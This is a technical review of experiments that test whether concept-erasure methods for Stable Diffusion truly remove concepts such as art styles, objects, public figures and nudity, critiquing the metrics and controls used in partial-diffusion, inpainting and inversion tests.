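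These numbers are rough because they come from captions under rows of images, each made with one fixed seed, and there is no count of how often the concept returned. The two captions for the dragon differ by a factor of 25. According to one caption, SDD successfully erased nudity, but according to the main text and another caption, nudity returned. SafeGen failed "in certain scenarios", with no rate given.

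The R2-D2 result has a different problem, because the original model may not have contributed to it. A fraction of 0.001 of 100 steps is a tenth of a step, and the published algorithm rounds down. Depending on whether the algorithm counts steps from zero or one, the original model ran either one step or none. If it ran none, the erased model drew R2-D2 from an ordinary prompt, which means the erasure had failed.

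Another reason *Starry Night* is a poor test of style is that people recognize it largely by its composition, with a dark cypress on the left, a village below and a bright moon in a turbulent sky. The original model has probably set much of that arrangement after 25 of 100 steps. An erased model could finish the picture in a generic painterly style and still produce something that looks like *Starry Night*. A prompt for a subject Van Gogh never painted would have been a better test of whether the erased model could reproduce his brushwork.

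### Two scores that point in conflicting directions

To put numbers on the results, Sharma and colleagues propose two scores. The Concept Confidence Score (CCS) uses a classifier trained to tell the original model's images for a prompt from the erased model's images. The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) compares image embeddings from the same kind of network. If $p_i$ is an image made by partial diffusion, $o_i$ one from the original model, $u_i$ one from the erased model, and $f$ the embedding, the versions for a concept that should be gone are

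$$\text{CCS}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[1 - P(\text{original} \mid p_i)\big], \qquad \text{CRS}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\cos\big(f(p_i), f(u_i)\big)$$

For concepts that should survive, the scores are

$$\text{CCS}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P(\text{original} \mid p_i), \qquad \text{CRS}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\cos\big(f(p_i), f(o_i)\big)\Big]$$

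If erasure succeeds, the partial-diffusion images of the erased concept should resemble the erased model's images, while those of a retained concept should still resemble the original model's. This determines whether a higher or lower value is better for each formula, but the paper often gives the opposite.

| Score | Better direction implied by the formula | Main text and tables | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
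| CCS, concept to forget | higher | lower | higher |
| CRS, concept to forget | higher | higher | lower |
| CCS, concept to retain | higher | higher | higher |
| CRS, concept to retain | lower | higher | higher |

The appendix also contains an arithmetic mistake. Its proof that $\text{CRS}_{\text{retain}}$ approaches 1 for a well-preserved concept relies on $1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\pi}{4}$ being 1, but it is 0.5. Under the formula, a perfectly preserved concept would score 0.5 and a completely unrelated image would score 1. The paper treats high values as good preservation, but the 0.98 score for C-3PO, another *Star Wars* robot, after the erasure of R2-D2 means almost no similarity to the original model's images under the formula.

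R2-D2 itself scores 0.98 on $\text{CCS}_{\text{forget}}$ and 0.04 on $\text{CRS}_{\text{forget}}$ with one of the three networks. Taken literally, the CCS score means the classifier was nearly certain that the images came from the erased model. But the CRS score corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with the erased model's images, so the two sets look nothing alike. The scores would agree if the published CCS values were the average of $P(\text{original} \mid p_i)$, without subtracting it from 1. That is probably what happened, and it would fit the paper's verdict of "very poor unlearning", but the text doesn't confirm this.

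Even on that reading, the scores are hard to use. The three networks give *Starry Night* values of 0.38, 0.18 and 0.40, which would mean the images looked more like the erased model's. For a plain bedroom, which the Van Gogh erasure should not have affected, they give 0.41, 0.99 and 0.45. Each score also averages over images made with different fractions, from those where the original model barely contributed to those where it ran more than half the steps. Adding more large fractions to the list would make any erasure look worse. The classifier also learns to identify which model made an image, which it could do from color or texture without recognizing the concept.

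Sharma and colleagues argue that the older measures miss concealment. For R2-D2, they report mean CLIP scores of 22.50 for the original model and 22.60 for the erased one. In later experiments by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, the original model's images averaged 30.2, while those from erased models averaged between 19.6 and 24.3 when the prompt named the concept, so CLIP can evidently detect a successful erasure. The lack of a gap for R2-D2 suggests that the erasure hardly worked on that prompt, or that something went wrong in the measurement. The first explanation would also account for R2-D2 returning at a fraction of 0.001.

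### Concealed or forgotten

*Unlearning or Concealment?* mainly claims that erasure methods separate a concept from its prompt but leave it in the model. Its formal arguments don't establish this. One proposition holds that there is some fraction at which the concept returns with high probability. That is true of any erased model, because at a fraction close to 1 the original model has drawn nearly the whole image. The proof also assumes that the erased model can turn a latent containing the concept into an image of it, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Another proof relies on the claim that erasure changes how prompts map to the initial noise but doesn't change the denoising process. In Stable Diffusion, however, the initial noise is random and doesn't depend on the prompt, and methods such as ESD retrain the denoiser.

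The definition of successful erasure is also too strict. It requires the probability of the concept to be near zero from any latent at any step, even after an adversary has altered the latent. As with Das and colleagues' standard, a model that had never learned the concept would fail if it were given a lightly noised picture of it.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion on a collection of flower pictures including the desert rose, a succulent with pink flowers, and another copy on the same collection without the desert rose. The first copy then began images of a desert rose and the second finished them. When the first copy ran about 55 percent of the steps or more, the second produced a desert rose. At lower fractions, its images became more abstract. The researchers compare the second copy's role at high fractions, which counts as copying in this report, to upscaling,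 where a program sharpens a picture whose content is already decided.

This is the closest the research comes to the comparison with a model that never learned the concept. At a fraction of 0.55, the noise level is about what a strength of 0.45 would give, with a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 0.54. Van Gogh's *Starry Night* returned under ESD-x at a fraction of 0.25, where the ratio is 0.06. If the desert rose is representative, a model without the relevant knowledge would have needed a latent with nine times as much signal relative to noise, which counts in favor of recovery. By the same standard, the portrait of Van Gogh under SDD is not evidence of concealment, because it returned only at 0.55, where the comparison model also succeeded. The paper nevertheless lists it as concealment.

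The comparison is imperfect because neither copy was trained from scratch, and Stable Diffusion had very likely seen desert roses in its original training data. A model that had never seen one might need even more help, which would strengthen the case for recovery at low fractions. But the threshold comes from one flower and one prompt, and a famous painting might become recognizable at a different point.

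*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues for a more useful standard, that if a model has truly lost a concept, slightly perturbing or adapting the model should not bring the concept back. It tests this with light fine-tuning. Applied to partial diffusion, the standard would treat a concept that returns after 5 percent of the steps very differently from one that returns after 55 percent. The broad claim that erasure methods conceal concepts rather than remove them is plausible for some of the methods Sharma and colleagues tested, but their evidence is mostly a few pictures at low fractions of the steps, and the scores add little to it.

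### Handing over after five or ten steps

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran a more systematic version, which they call diffusion completion. They used ten kinds of object (English springer spaniels, airliners, garbage trucks, parachutes, cassette players, chainsaws, tench, French horns, golf balls and churches) and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). For each concept, they made erased models with UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, RECE, STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent. According to their project page, they generated more than 100,000 images for the whole study, which includes several other tests.

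The erased model takes over after 5 or 10 of 50 steps. According to the project page, the recovered concepts appear with the original prompt, so the erased model evidently receives the concept's name here too. The table shows how often a classifier ranked the erased object first.

| Model that finishes the image | No help from the original model | Handover after 5 steps | Handover after 10 steps |
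|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The original model's rate doesn't change because finishing its own image is ordinary generation. When the original model runs the first five steps, UCE's rate rises from 4.4 percent to more than half the original model's. The same five steps make almost no difference for task vectors and gradient ascent.

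RECE resists adversarial prompt searches fairly well. UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimizes a prompt's tokens to bring back an erased concept, recovered the object in 7.2 percent of RECE's images, compared with 26.8 percent of UCE's. The two methods' recovery rates are much closer when the original model runs the first five denoising steps. RECE edits only the matrices that process the prompt, and an object already forming in the latent doesn't pass through them.

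UCE's recovery is unsurprising because Lu and colleagues configured it to map the erased concept to the empty prompt, so naming the concept does little to steer the model toward or away from it. ESD should do more to steer the image away from the concept. But ESD-x scores almost as high as UCE after five steps, so its steering often fails once the object has started to take shape.

It is unclear which dataset the classifier was trained on. The main text says ImageNet, which has a thousand classes in its standard form, while the appendix describes a ResNet-50 network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset. A network with only ten labels might classify any large truck as a garbage truck because no other label would be closer. The near-zero scores in the first column make this unlikely, and airliners, one of the ten objects, aren't an Imagenette class. The appendix also limits the classifier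 results to objects, so the table probably doesn't cover painting styles. For styles, a picture shows Van Gogh's manner returning under UCE after only five steps.

CLIP scores, which also cover the styles, give much the same ranking. RECE's average CLIP score is 28.82 for both handovers, even though its classifier accuracy rises by nine points, so one of the two averages may be a copying error. The rise in accuracy for ESD-u, from 32.5 to 36.9 percent, is also uncertain, because the reported standard deviations are 3.2 and 3.0 points.

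The first column also depends on the sampler. Lu and colleagues used a deterministic sampler by default. When they switched to one that adds fresh noise at every step, still with no help from the original model, accuracy rose to 20.4 percent for ESD-x, 16.9 percent for UCE and 13.0 percent for ESD-u. The gap between the first two columns therefore partly reflects how easily these models move back towards the concept after any disturbance.

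### Why a half-finished image isn't a noised photograph

By the count of remaining steps, the two handovers correspond to strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. But a photograph noised to that level and a generation stopped there are different inputs. The deterministic update that Lu and colleagues use makes it possible to say how different. Going from step $t$ to a less noisy step $s$, it can be rearranged as

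$$\frac{z_s}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}} = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} + (r_s - r_t)\,\hat z_0, \qquad r_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\hat z_0$ is the model's current prediction of the clean latent. Each step adds a small amount of that prediction to the latent, and the amounts add up. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, with 50 steps starting from step 981, they come to the following.

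| Handover | Next step, out of 1,000 | Weight of a photograph noised to that step | Total weight of the original model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | 881 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| After 10 steps | 781 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

A half-finished image thus contains less image information than a photograph noised to the same step. When the latent is almost pure noise, the model's prediction is close to a blurry average of many garbage trucks, somewhat exaggerated by guidance. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) likewise associates early steps with coarse structure and late steps with fine detail. The erased model therefore supplies much of the detail in a sharp, recognizable truck, whereas a noised photograph already contains faint traces of real rivets and hydraulic arms.

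The half-finished image is also easier to complete than a noised photograph for other reasons. The original model builds the truck around the noise it started from, whereas noise added to a photograph is unrelated to what the photograph shows. If the starting noise is slightly darker at the lower left, the truck may end up there, and the noise left in the latent then supports the same layout. The original model also tends to begin the kind of truck it usually generates, while a photograph might show an unusual truck from an awkward angle. The erased model shares most of the original's weights and probably many of its tendencies.

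Diffusion completion also differs from methods that use inverted latents. In one setup from Weng and colleagues, an unedited model inverts a photograph and the erased model regenerates it. This also divides the work between two models, but the first encodes a complete, existing picture. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) used inversion to find latents from which erased models produce high-quality images of erased concepts. Such a latent can encode much of the target picture. Diffusion completion leaves less room for this because it starts from ordinary random noise rather than a latent fitted to a target image.

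### How much of the rise is the original model's work

Moving the handover from after step 5 to after step 10 raises UCE's rate by 19 points, STEREO's by 18 and ESD-x's by 17. In one sense the original model causes the whole increase, because the only change is that it runs steps 6 to 10 in place of the erased model. Those five steps matter more than the first five because they raise the total weight of the original model's predictions from 0.06 to 0.13, and the predictions are clearer by then.

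That leaves two explanations for the rise. The extra steps may draw enough of the truck that almost any denoiser would finish it, which would be closer to copying. Or they may carry the image past the point where the erased model can still steer it away from a truck, so that the erased model draws the rest from what its own weights still encode, which would be recovery.

The result depends on the erasure method as well as the latent. After the original model runs the first ten steps, UCE produces the object in 62.1 percent of images and gradient ascent in 3.2 percent. General damage to the gradient-ascent models doesn't explain a gap that large, because they still draw unrelated concepts recognizably in 52.2 percent of images. However, gradient ascent deliberately makes the denoiser worse on noisy images of the concept. A model that had never seen a garbage truck might finish a partly drawn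 one more often, so 3.2 percent isn't a reliable lower bound.

The missing lower bound affects STEREO's recovery score much more than UCE's. In the recovery measure from the previous section, the original model's rate is 78 percent. If a model never trained on these objects would score 3 percent after ten steps, recovery would be 79 percent for UCE and 24 percent for STEREO. If it would score 20 percent, recovery would be 73 percent for UCE and 2 percent for STEREO. The desert rose result favors the lower figure, since the comparison model there needed about 55 percent of the steps and these handovers come after 10 and 20 percent. However, a result for one flower isn't enough to establish the figure for ten other objects.

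Lu and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use the original model. They added extra noise after each denoising step, made 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise, and kept the one with the highest CLIP score. Picking the best of 24 inflates the rates, but the concept can only have come from the erased model.

| Method | Extra noise, best of 24 | Handover after 5 steps | Handover after 10 steps |
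|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| ESD-u | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| UCE | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| Task vectors | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% |

For ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE, this is good evidence that the weights still hold the objects, so recovery more likely explains most of what they produce after five steps. Task vectors suppress the objects less well here than in diffusion completion, which shows that an erased model can retain a concept even if it rarely finishes a picture of it that another model began. STEREO shows the reverse pattern. Extra noise brings back almost nothing and textual inversion only 6.3 percent, but when the original model runs the first ten steps, the object appears in about a fifth of images, though the original model could have drawn it in many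 of those.

Two easy additions to the test would narrow this down. The original model could finish the same latents with an empty prompt, which would show how often a partly formed truck becomes a complete one without a prompt steering the result. The test could also reverse the order of the models, with the erased model running the first steps and the original model the rest. If the object seldom appeared, the erasure would be having most of its effect in the early steps, which the original model runs in the existing test.

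## Filling in a masked part of a picture

In inpainting, the model fills in only the masked area of an image, unlike in diffusion completion, where it generates the whole image but performs only the later denoising steps. If a mask covers the middle of a garbage truck, the cab and wheels may still be visible, and the model only has to draw what joins them.

### Two ways to inpaint with a diffusion model

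*Diffusion Models for Earth Observation Use-cases* (2023) uses two inpainting designs on satellite images. One takes an ordinary denoiser and mixes the visible part of the picture back in after every step. The other gives the denoiser the mask and the masked picture as extra inputs.

The best-known version of the first design is *RePaint* (2022). Sampling starts from pure noise, and at each step the denoiser works on the whole image, as in ordinary generation. The sampler then throws away the result outside the mask and puts the supplied picture there, with noise added to match. If $m$ is 1 where the picture is visible and 0 where the mask covers it, the update is

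$$z_{t-1}^{\text{known}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon, \qquad z_{t-1} = m \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{known}} + (1-m)\odot z_{t-1}^{\text{gen}}$$

where $z_0$ is the latent of the supplied picture and $z^{\text{gen}}$ is the denoiser's result. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which fills in readings from dead regions of a particle detector, gives the formula in this form. The algorithm printed in *RePaint* lacks the square root on the noise weight, probably by mistake. Because $\bar\alpha_0$ is 1, the last step restores the visible region exactly.

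The denoiser's self-attention and convolutions carry information from the visible region into the masked one, but only faintly at first. At step 750, about a quarter of the way through a run, the visible picture's weight is only 0.24. The model therefore determines the broad layout of the fill while the surroundings still look like static. Even so, it may be able to infer a truck from the surroundings well before a person could see one.

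*MGE-LDM* (2025), a paper on generating music, explains a known weakness of this design. The noise added to the visible region is independent of the fill, so the two can fail to match. RePaint reduces this mismatch by going back one step and denoising again, several times at each noise level, which multiplies the computation. The standard Stable Diffusion pipeline in Hugging Face's Diffusers library doesn't repeat steps, so a fill may clash with its surroundings because of the sampler, even when the model can generate the object well.

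Stable Diffusion's inpainting model follows the second design. According to its model card, *stable diffusion inpainting*, the model started from the weights of version 1.2 and was trained for 595,000 ordinary steps, then 440,000 inpainting steps. Its denoiser takes nine input channels instead of the usual four. The five extra channels hold the encoded masked picture and the mask, so the model receives the surroundings without noise from the first step. The mask covered the whole picture in a quarter of the training examples.

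Hugging Face's *Inpainting* documentation compares an ordinary model with an inpainting model on the same picture. The ordinary model left a visible outline around the filled area. The inpainting model blended the fill in better but was more likely to change the area outside the mask.

Only the first design can use erased weights without conversion, because an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 keeps the four-channel denoiser that this design uses. To test an erasure in the nine-channel model, researchers would have to run the erasure again on that model or add the weight changes from version 1.4 to it. UCE and RECE would be the easiest to transfer, because the cross-attention matrices they edit have the same shape in both models. But the inpainting model was trained much further, so an edit calculated for version 1.4 might work less well there. If an erased garbage truck then reappeared,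 the poor transfer could be the cause.

### The test with a central mask

Lu and colleagues ran the most detailed inpainting test of erased models, using the same seven methods and thirteen concepts as their diffusion completion test. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the source pictures, each 512 by 512 pixels. A mask of 225 by 225 pixels covered the center of each picture, about 19 percent of its area. The prompt named the erased concept.

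They describe the pipeline as Diffusers' StableDiffusionInpaintPipeline, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It's unclear which design they used, because the pipeline accepts both kinds of denoiser and Hugging Face also hosts the nine-channel model under the 1.5 name. They more likely used the first design, since their erased models are copies of the ordinary version 1.4 and they don't mention converting them to nine channels. In that case, version 1.5 would have supplied only the parts around the denoiser, such as the encoder and decoder.

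The description doesn't give a denoising strength either. The default in Hugging Face's *Text-Guided Image Inpainting* documentation is 1.0 with 50 steps, and at that setting the masked area starts as pure noise.

The table gives the CLIP scores inside the mask and the share of pictures in which the classifier ranked the erased object first, both with standard deviations. For comparison, the middle column shows the CLIP score of images generated from the prompt alone.

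| Model | CLIP score inside the mask | CLIP score, prompt alone | Classifier accuracy after inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 ± 2.2 | 30.2 | 77.7% ± 1.5 |
| UCE | 26.9 ± 3.3 | 22.4 | 69.1% ± 1.8 |
| ESD-x | 26.8 ± 3.1 | 21.1 | 69.1% ± 1.9 |
| RECE | 26.3 ± 2.7 | 21.2 | 68.2% ± 1.8 |
| Task vectors | 25.9 ± 2.6 | 23.1 | 66.8% ± 1.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 ± 2.4 | 24.3 | 61.7% ± 2.4 |
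| ESD-u | 23.9 ± 3.1 | 20.9 | 68.5% ± 1.7 |
| STEREO | 22.7 ± 3.0 | 19.6 | 63.8% ± 2.0 |

Lu and colleagues describe the standard deviations as variation across runs. But three points would be a surprisingly large standard deviation for averages over a hundred or more images, so for the CLIP scores they may actually describe variation across individual images. If so, the averages are more precise than they look, and a gap like the 4.2 points between UCE and STEREO is real. The 0.1-point gap between UCE and ESD-x is too small to be meaningful in either case.

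### Why the classifier says little

STEREO's accuracy rises from zero with only a prompt to 63.8 percent with inpainting. Nearly all of that rise must come from the 81 percent of the picture that the model didn't generate. Lu and colleagues limited the CLIP score to the masked area because the surroundings would inflate it, but they mention no such limit for the classifier, which evidently scored the whole picture.

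Suppose a garbage truck fills a centered rectangle of 400 by 300 pixels. The mask hides 42 percent of it and probably leaves the wheels and both ends visible. A classifier could recognize many such trucks even if the masked area were plain gray. The same mask would cover all of a golf ball 200 pixels across, leaving only the grass. The test therefore differs greatly among the ten objects, and an average over all of them obscures these differences.

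An easy control would be to run the classifier on the pictures with the square left gray. The recognition rate for these pictures could then stand in for the never-trained model's rate in the recovery measure $R$. If the classifier recognized 60 percent of them, gradient ascent's 61.7 percent would give an $R$ of about 10 percent, and UCE's 69.1 percent would give 51 percent. If it recognized only 40 percent, the $R$ values would be 58 and 77 percent. Without this number, it's impossible to say whether the gradient-ascent models contributed almost nothing or more than half of what the original model did. The gray square isn't a perfect lower bound, because a bad fill, such as a tree growing through the middle of the truck, might confuse the classifier more than a gray patch.

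### What the score inside the mask adds

Scoring only the masked area is a clear improvement. The original model scores just 0.7 points lower than it does on whole images generated from a prompt, so the central square usually contains enough of the concept for CLIP to recognize it. However, a model can earn some of this score without any knowledge of the concept. If a green metal panel extends into the mask from both sides, almost any competent denoiser will continue the panel with its color and seams, and CLIP may score the result as somewhat similar to a truck.

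Some fill-in algorithms use no trained network and copy patches from the surrounding image. Running one on the same pictures would show how high a score is possible just by continuing the surroundings. Any score above that would need another explanation, which could still be what the model learned about trucks in general rather than about garbage trucks.

As with whole images, the CLIP score doesn't measure how often the object appears. RECE's images averaged 27.9 under the UnlearnDiffAtk search, and the classifier found the object in 7.2 percent of them. UCE's images averaged almost the same, 27.7, after a five-step handover, but the classifier found the object in 42.7 percent of them. The score of 25.9 inside the mask for task vectors could therefore reflect many recognizable fills or few. Running the classifier on the masked square as well would have helped, although a network trained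 on whole objects might do badly on a close-up of a truck's side.

The prompt also affects the comparison. Since UCE makes the erased concept's name act much like an empty prompt here, its score of 26.9 may be close to what the original model would score with no prompt. If so, UCE has barely changed the model's ability to complete a truck and has only removed the help that the word would give. Running the original model with no prompt would be an easy way to separate the effect of losing the word from the effect of losing the knowledge.

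Lu and colleagues infer from the inpainting and extra-noise tests that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u still encode the concept and only steer weakly away from it. UCE and ESD-x fit this conclusion, with the two highest inpainting scores of the seven methods. But ESD-u scores 23.9, lower than gradient ascent and task vectors, the two methods that are supposed to destroy the concept. The evidence that ESD-u retains the concept therefore has to come from the other tests, in which the concept did return. The prompt may explain the low inpainting score, because it named the concept and ESD-u learned to steer away when the concept is named.

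### *Starry Night* with a hole in it

Lu and colleagues stress that models edited with task vectors resist adversarial prompts but still fill in recognizable images of erased concepts. One such model, with Van Gogh erased, filled in the missing middle of *Starry Night*. Textual inversion and a ten-step handover each bring back the erased object in only about 6 percent of these models' images.

These failures are a reason to doubt that the model retains much of the erased concept. After a handover, the latent contains only the beginnings of a picture, and task-vector models rarely finish it. They do much better with a central mask, which leaves most of the painting clearly visible. The simplest explanation is that the model infers what to paint from the surrounding brushwork, but the published scores can't rule out that a weak memory survives and needs a very strong cue.

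This is harder with styles than with objects. A model not trained on any Van Gogh paintings could still fill the hole by continuing the swirling blue strokes around it. The result would be in Van Gogh's style, which the erasure was meant to remove, whereas continuing the texture of a garbage truck gives only a plausible piece of metal. Three of the thirteen concepts are styles, so this problem also affects part of the average CLIP score.

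*Starry Night* offers a sharper test because it is a particular painting. The largest swirl in the sky lies near the middle of the canvas. If a fill reproduced that swirl in its correct shape and place, and the swirl couldn't be inferred from the visible strokes, the information would almost certainly have come from the weights. A low LPIPS distance between the fill and the hidden part could show this. A close match here suggests memory because the model couldn't see the hidden part, unlike in image-to-image translation, where a close match with the supplied picture suggests copying. A generic patch of swirls would be much weaker evidence of memory.

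This works only if the model receives no information about the masked part. Encoding the full picture before applying the mask leaks a little of that part, because the encoder's convolutions overlap and the latent cells just outside the mask contain traces of the pixels inside. Blanking the pixels before encoding would be safer.

### Forgetting, damage or disruption

STEREO and gradient ascent have the lowest accuracy after inpainting, and STEREO also has the lowest CLIP score inside the mask. They also do the most harm to other concepts, where their accuracies are 52.8 and 52.2 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE. This general damage might well contribute to their low inpainting accuracy, since a model that has trouble drawing an unerased concept, such as a French horn, may also have trouble completing an erased one, such as a garbage truck.

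CLIP scores on unrelated concepts can be used to roughly estimate how much this matters. The table shows how far four methods score below UCE, first on the masked area and then on images of unrelated concepts.

| Method | Points below UCE inside the mask | Points below UCE on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| ESD-u | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Task vectors | 1.0 | 1.8 |

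General damage could account for all of gradient ascent's deficit and about half of STEREO's. It explains little of ESD-u's, so the evidence for an effect specific to the erased concept is strongest for ESD-u, though that effect may only be its response to the concept's name. Subtracting these CLIP scores is crude because one column measures fills and the other measures whole images, so a one-point difference may not mean the same thing in both.

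The direct control would have each erased model inpaint things it should still be able to generate. For example, a model with garbage trucks erased would fill in the middle of a French horn, with the same mask and settings. Lu and colleagues give inpainting scores only for the erased concepts. If the STEREO model filled in French horns nearly as well as the original model did but failed on garbage trucks, damage to the model would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

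Even then, a poor fill doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten the concept. Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to get pictures like the visible region wrong, so the denoiser may fill the masked part badly for that reason. The gradient-ascent models score only half a point higher with 81 percent of the picture visible than with a prompt alone, while UCE gains 4.5 points. A model that had never learned about garbage trucks should benefit from the visible edges and colors, and it might beat gradient ascent on this test.

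The inpainting score is a weaker test of the same models than diffusion completion, so this result doesn't overturn the evidence from diffusion completion, where general damage couldn't explain gradient ascent's low rate.

### Mask size, position and strength

The size of the mask does for inpainting roughly what denoising strength does for image-to-image translation. A tiny mask leaves nearly everything to copy, and a mask over the whole picture turns the task into ordinary generation. A simple model of an image gives some idea of the range in between. Take a line across a square mask of width $D$, and suppose that the correlation between two points on the line falls by a factor of $e$ every $L$ pixels. The two edges together then predict this share of the variance at the midpoint:

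$$R^2 = \frac{2}{1+e^{D/L}}$$

The next table uses an $L$ of 200 pixels for broad areas of light and dark, and 50 pixels for medium-sized features.

| Mask width | Share of a 512-pixel picture | Predictable, broad areas | Predictable, medium features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 4% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 225 pixels | 19% | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 350 pixels | 47% | 0.30 | under 0.01 |
| 450 pixels | 77% | 0.19 | under 0.01 |

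With the mask that Lu and colleagues used, the surroundings determine about half of the broad pattern at the center, and more near the mask's edge. The true share at the center is probably higher, because real pictures also have edges above and below the hole, and objects have far more structure than a single correlation can describe. For example, a person who sees two wheels and a cab knows a good deal about what lies between them.

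Noise weakens the whole picture and removes fine detail first, while a mask removes one area completely and leaves the rest intact. Heavy noise is therefore the better test for a painting style, because even a large mask may leave enough brushwork to imitate. A well-placed mask can be better for an object whose identity depends on a few parts. For example, a garbage truck without its rear hopper and lifting arm looks much like an ordinary truck. If the mask covers those parts and an erased model restores them, this is fairly good evidence that the model has recovered the concept, whereas restoring a side panel is very weak evidence.

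Lu and colleagues mask a central square regardless of where these parts are. A mask drawn around the whole object would hide more of what identifies it and would be consistent across objects such as golf balls and churches. An even harder version would reverse the mask, keeping only the central 19 percent of the picture and having the model draw the rest. Hugging Face also describes a Diffusers option that crops the picture closely around the mask before filling the masked area. With a margin of 32 pixels around a 225-pixel mask, the visible part would shrink from 81 to 39 percent of the model's input. The object would also take up more of that input, so cropping changes more than the amount of context.

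If strength is set below 1, the masked area starts from a noised copy of the hidden picture, so the model is given some of what it is supposed to invent. Hugging Face illustrates 0.6 among other settings, and at 0.6 the hidden picture still has a weight of about 0.40 on Stable Diffusion's schedule. An inpainting test at that setting is largely image-to-image translation with the area outside the mask preserved, so a returning garbage truck would be little evidence of recovery at any mask size. At a strength of 1, the evidence depends only on the mask. A useful experiment would therefore keep the strength at 1 and enlarge the mask in steps, from a small patch to the whole object, with the original model filling the same masked areas from the same noise for comparison.

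## Reconstructing faces, characters and nudity with an empty prompt

Das and colleagues started from whole pictures, whereas inpainting hides part of a picture and makes the model fill it in. They converted the pictures into noise with a procedure called DDPM inversion, then had erased models turn the noise back into pictures with an empty prompt. The concepts came back almost unchanged, and the researchers concluded that current methods don't erase them. But DDPM inversion can return almost any picture from almost any model, so the result is weak evidence about what the weights retain.

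### What came back

The experiment covered six public figures, two characters (Grumpy Cat and R2-D2) and nudity. Das and colleagues used 50 generated pictures of each concept and repeated the reconstruction five times. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with copies edited by UCE, MACE and the task-vector method Moderator.

Pixel error is the straight-line distance between input and output over all the color values of a 512-by-512 picture, and it can reach about 887. The face classifier's score is the share of outputs in which it identified the right person.

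| Concept | Measure | Original model | Moderator | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public figures, average | LPIPS | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| | Pixel error | 113.4 | 87.1 | 70.6 | 91.7 |
| | CLIP score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| | Face classifier | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Grumpy Cat | LPIPS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | Pixel error | 33.04 | 33.09 | 33.00 | 33.05 |
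| R2-D2 | LPIPS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | Pixel error | 37.96 | 38.10 | 38.05 | 37.96 |
| Nudity | LPIPS | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Pixel error | 12.19 | 12.20 | 12.22 | 12.20 |

Das and colleagues count an erasure as effective if, compared with the original model, it raises LPIPS and pixel error and lowers the CLIP score, each by more than the standard deviation. They found only two cases of partial success, Moderator on one public figure and UCE on another, and even then the faces looked nearly identical. For most of the other public figures, the erased models reproduced the picture more closely than the original model did. They suggest that diffusion models may rely on different weights for editing than for generating from text.

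The CLIP scores add little. The original model scored between 0.23 and 0.26, so by Das and colleagues' threshold of 0.25, four of the nine concepts counted as missing even before erasure. The score can fall much lower, but only when more than the face changes.

The face classifier is a better measure here. It identified the correct person in at least 86 percent of outputs for every person and erasure method, so the likenesses did return. For nudity, LPIPS was 0.01 in every condition, so the outputs were practically identical to the inputs, with or without erasure.

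### Why the weights cancel out

Das and colleagues took their inversion method from Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*. It works with samplers that add fresh noise at every step. Such a sampler gets from one latent to the next by

$$z_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(z_t) + \sigma_t\,u_t$$

where $\mu_\theta(z_t)$ is the model's estimate of the next latent, $u_t$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. In ordinary generation, the sampler draws $u_t$ at random. Inversion works out which values of $u_t$ would lead to a given picture.

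To do this, it first makes a noisy version of the picture at every noise level, without using the denoiser. That gives a complete list of latents from $z_T$, the noisiest, down to $z_0$, the clean one. The noise needed to get from each latent to the next is then

$$u_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(z_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

The procedure stores $z_T$ and all these noise values. When the sampler uses them later, the model's estimate cancels:

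$$\mu_\theta(z_t) + \sigma_t \cdot \frac{z_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(z_t)}{\sigma_t} = z_{t-1}$$

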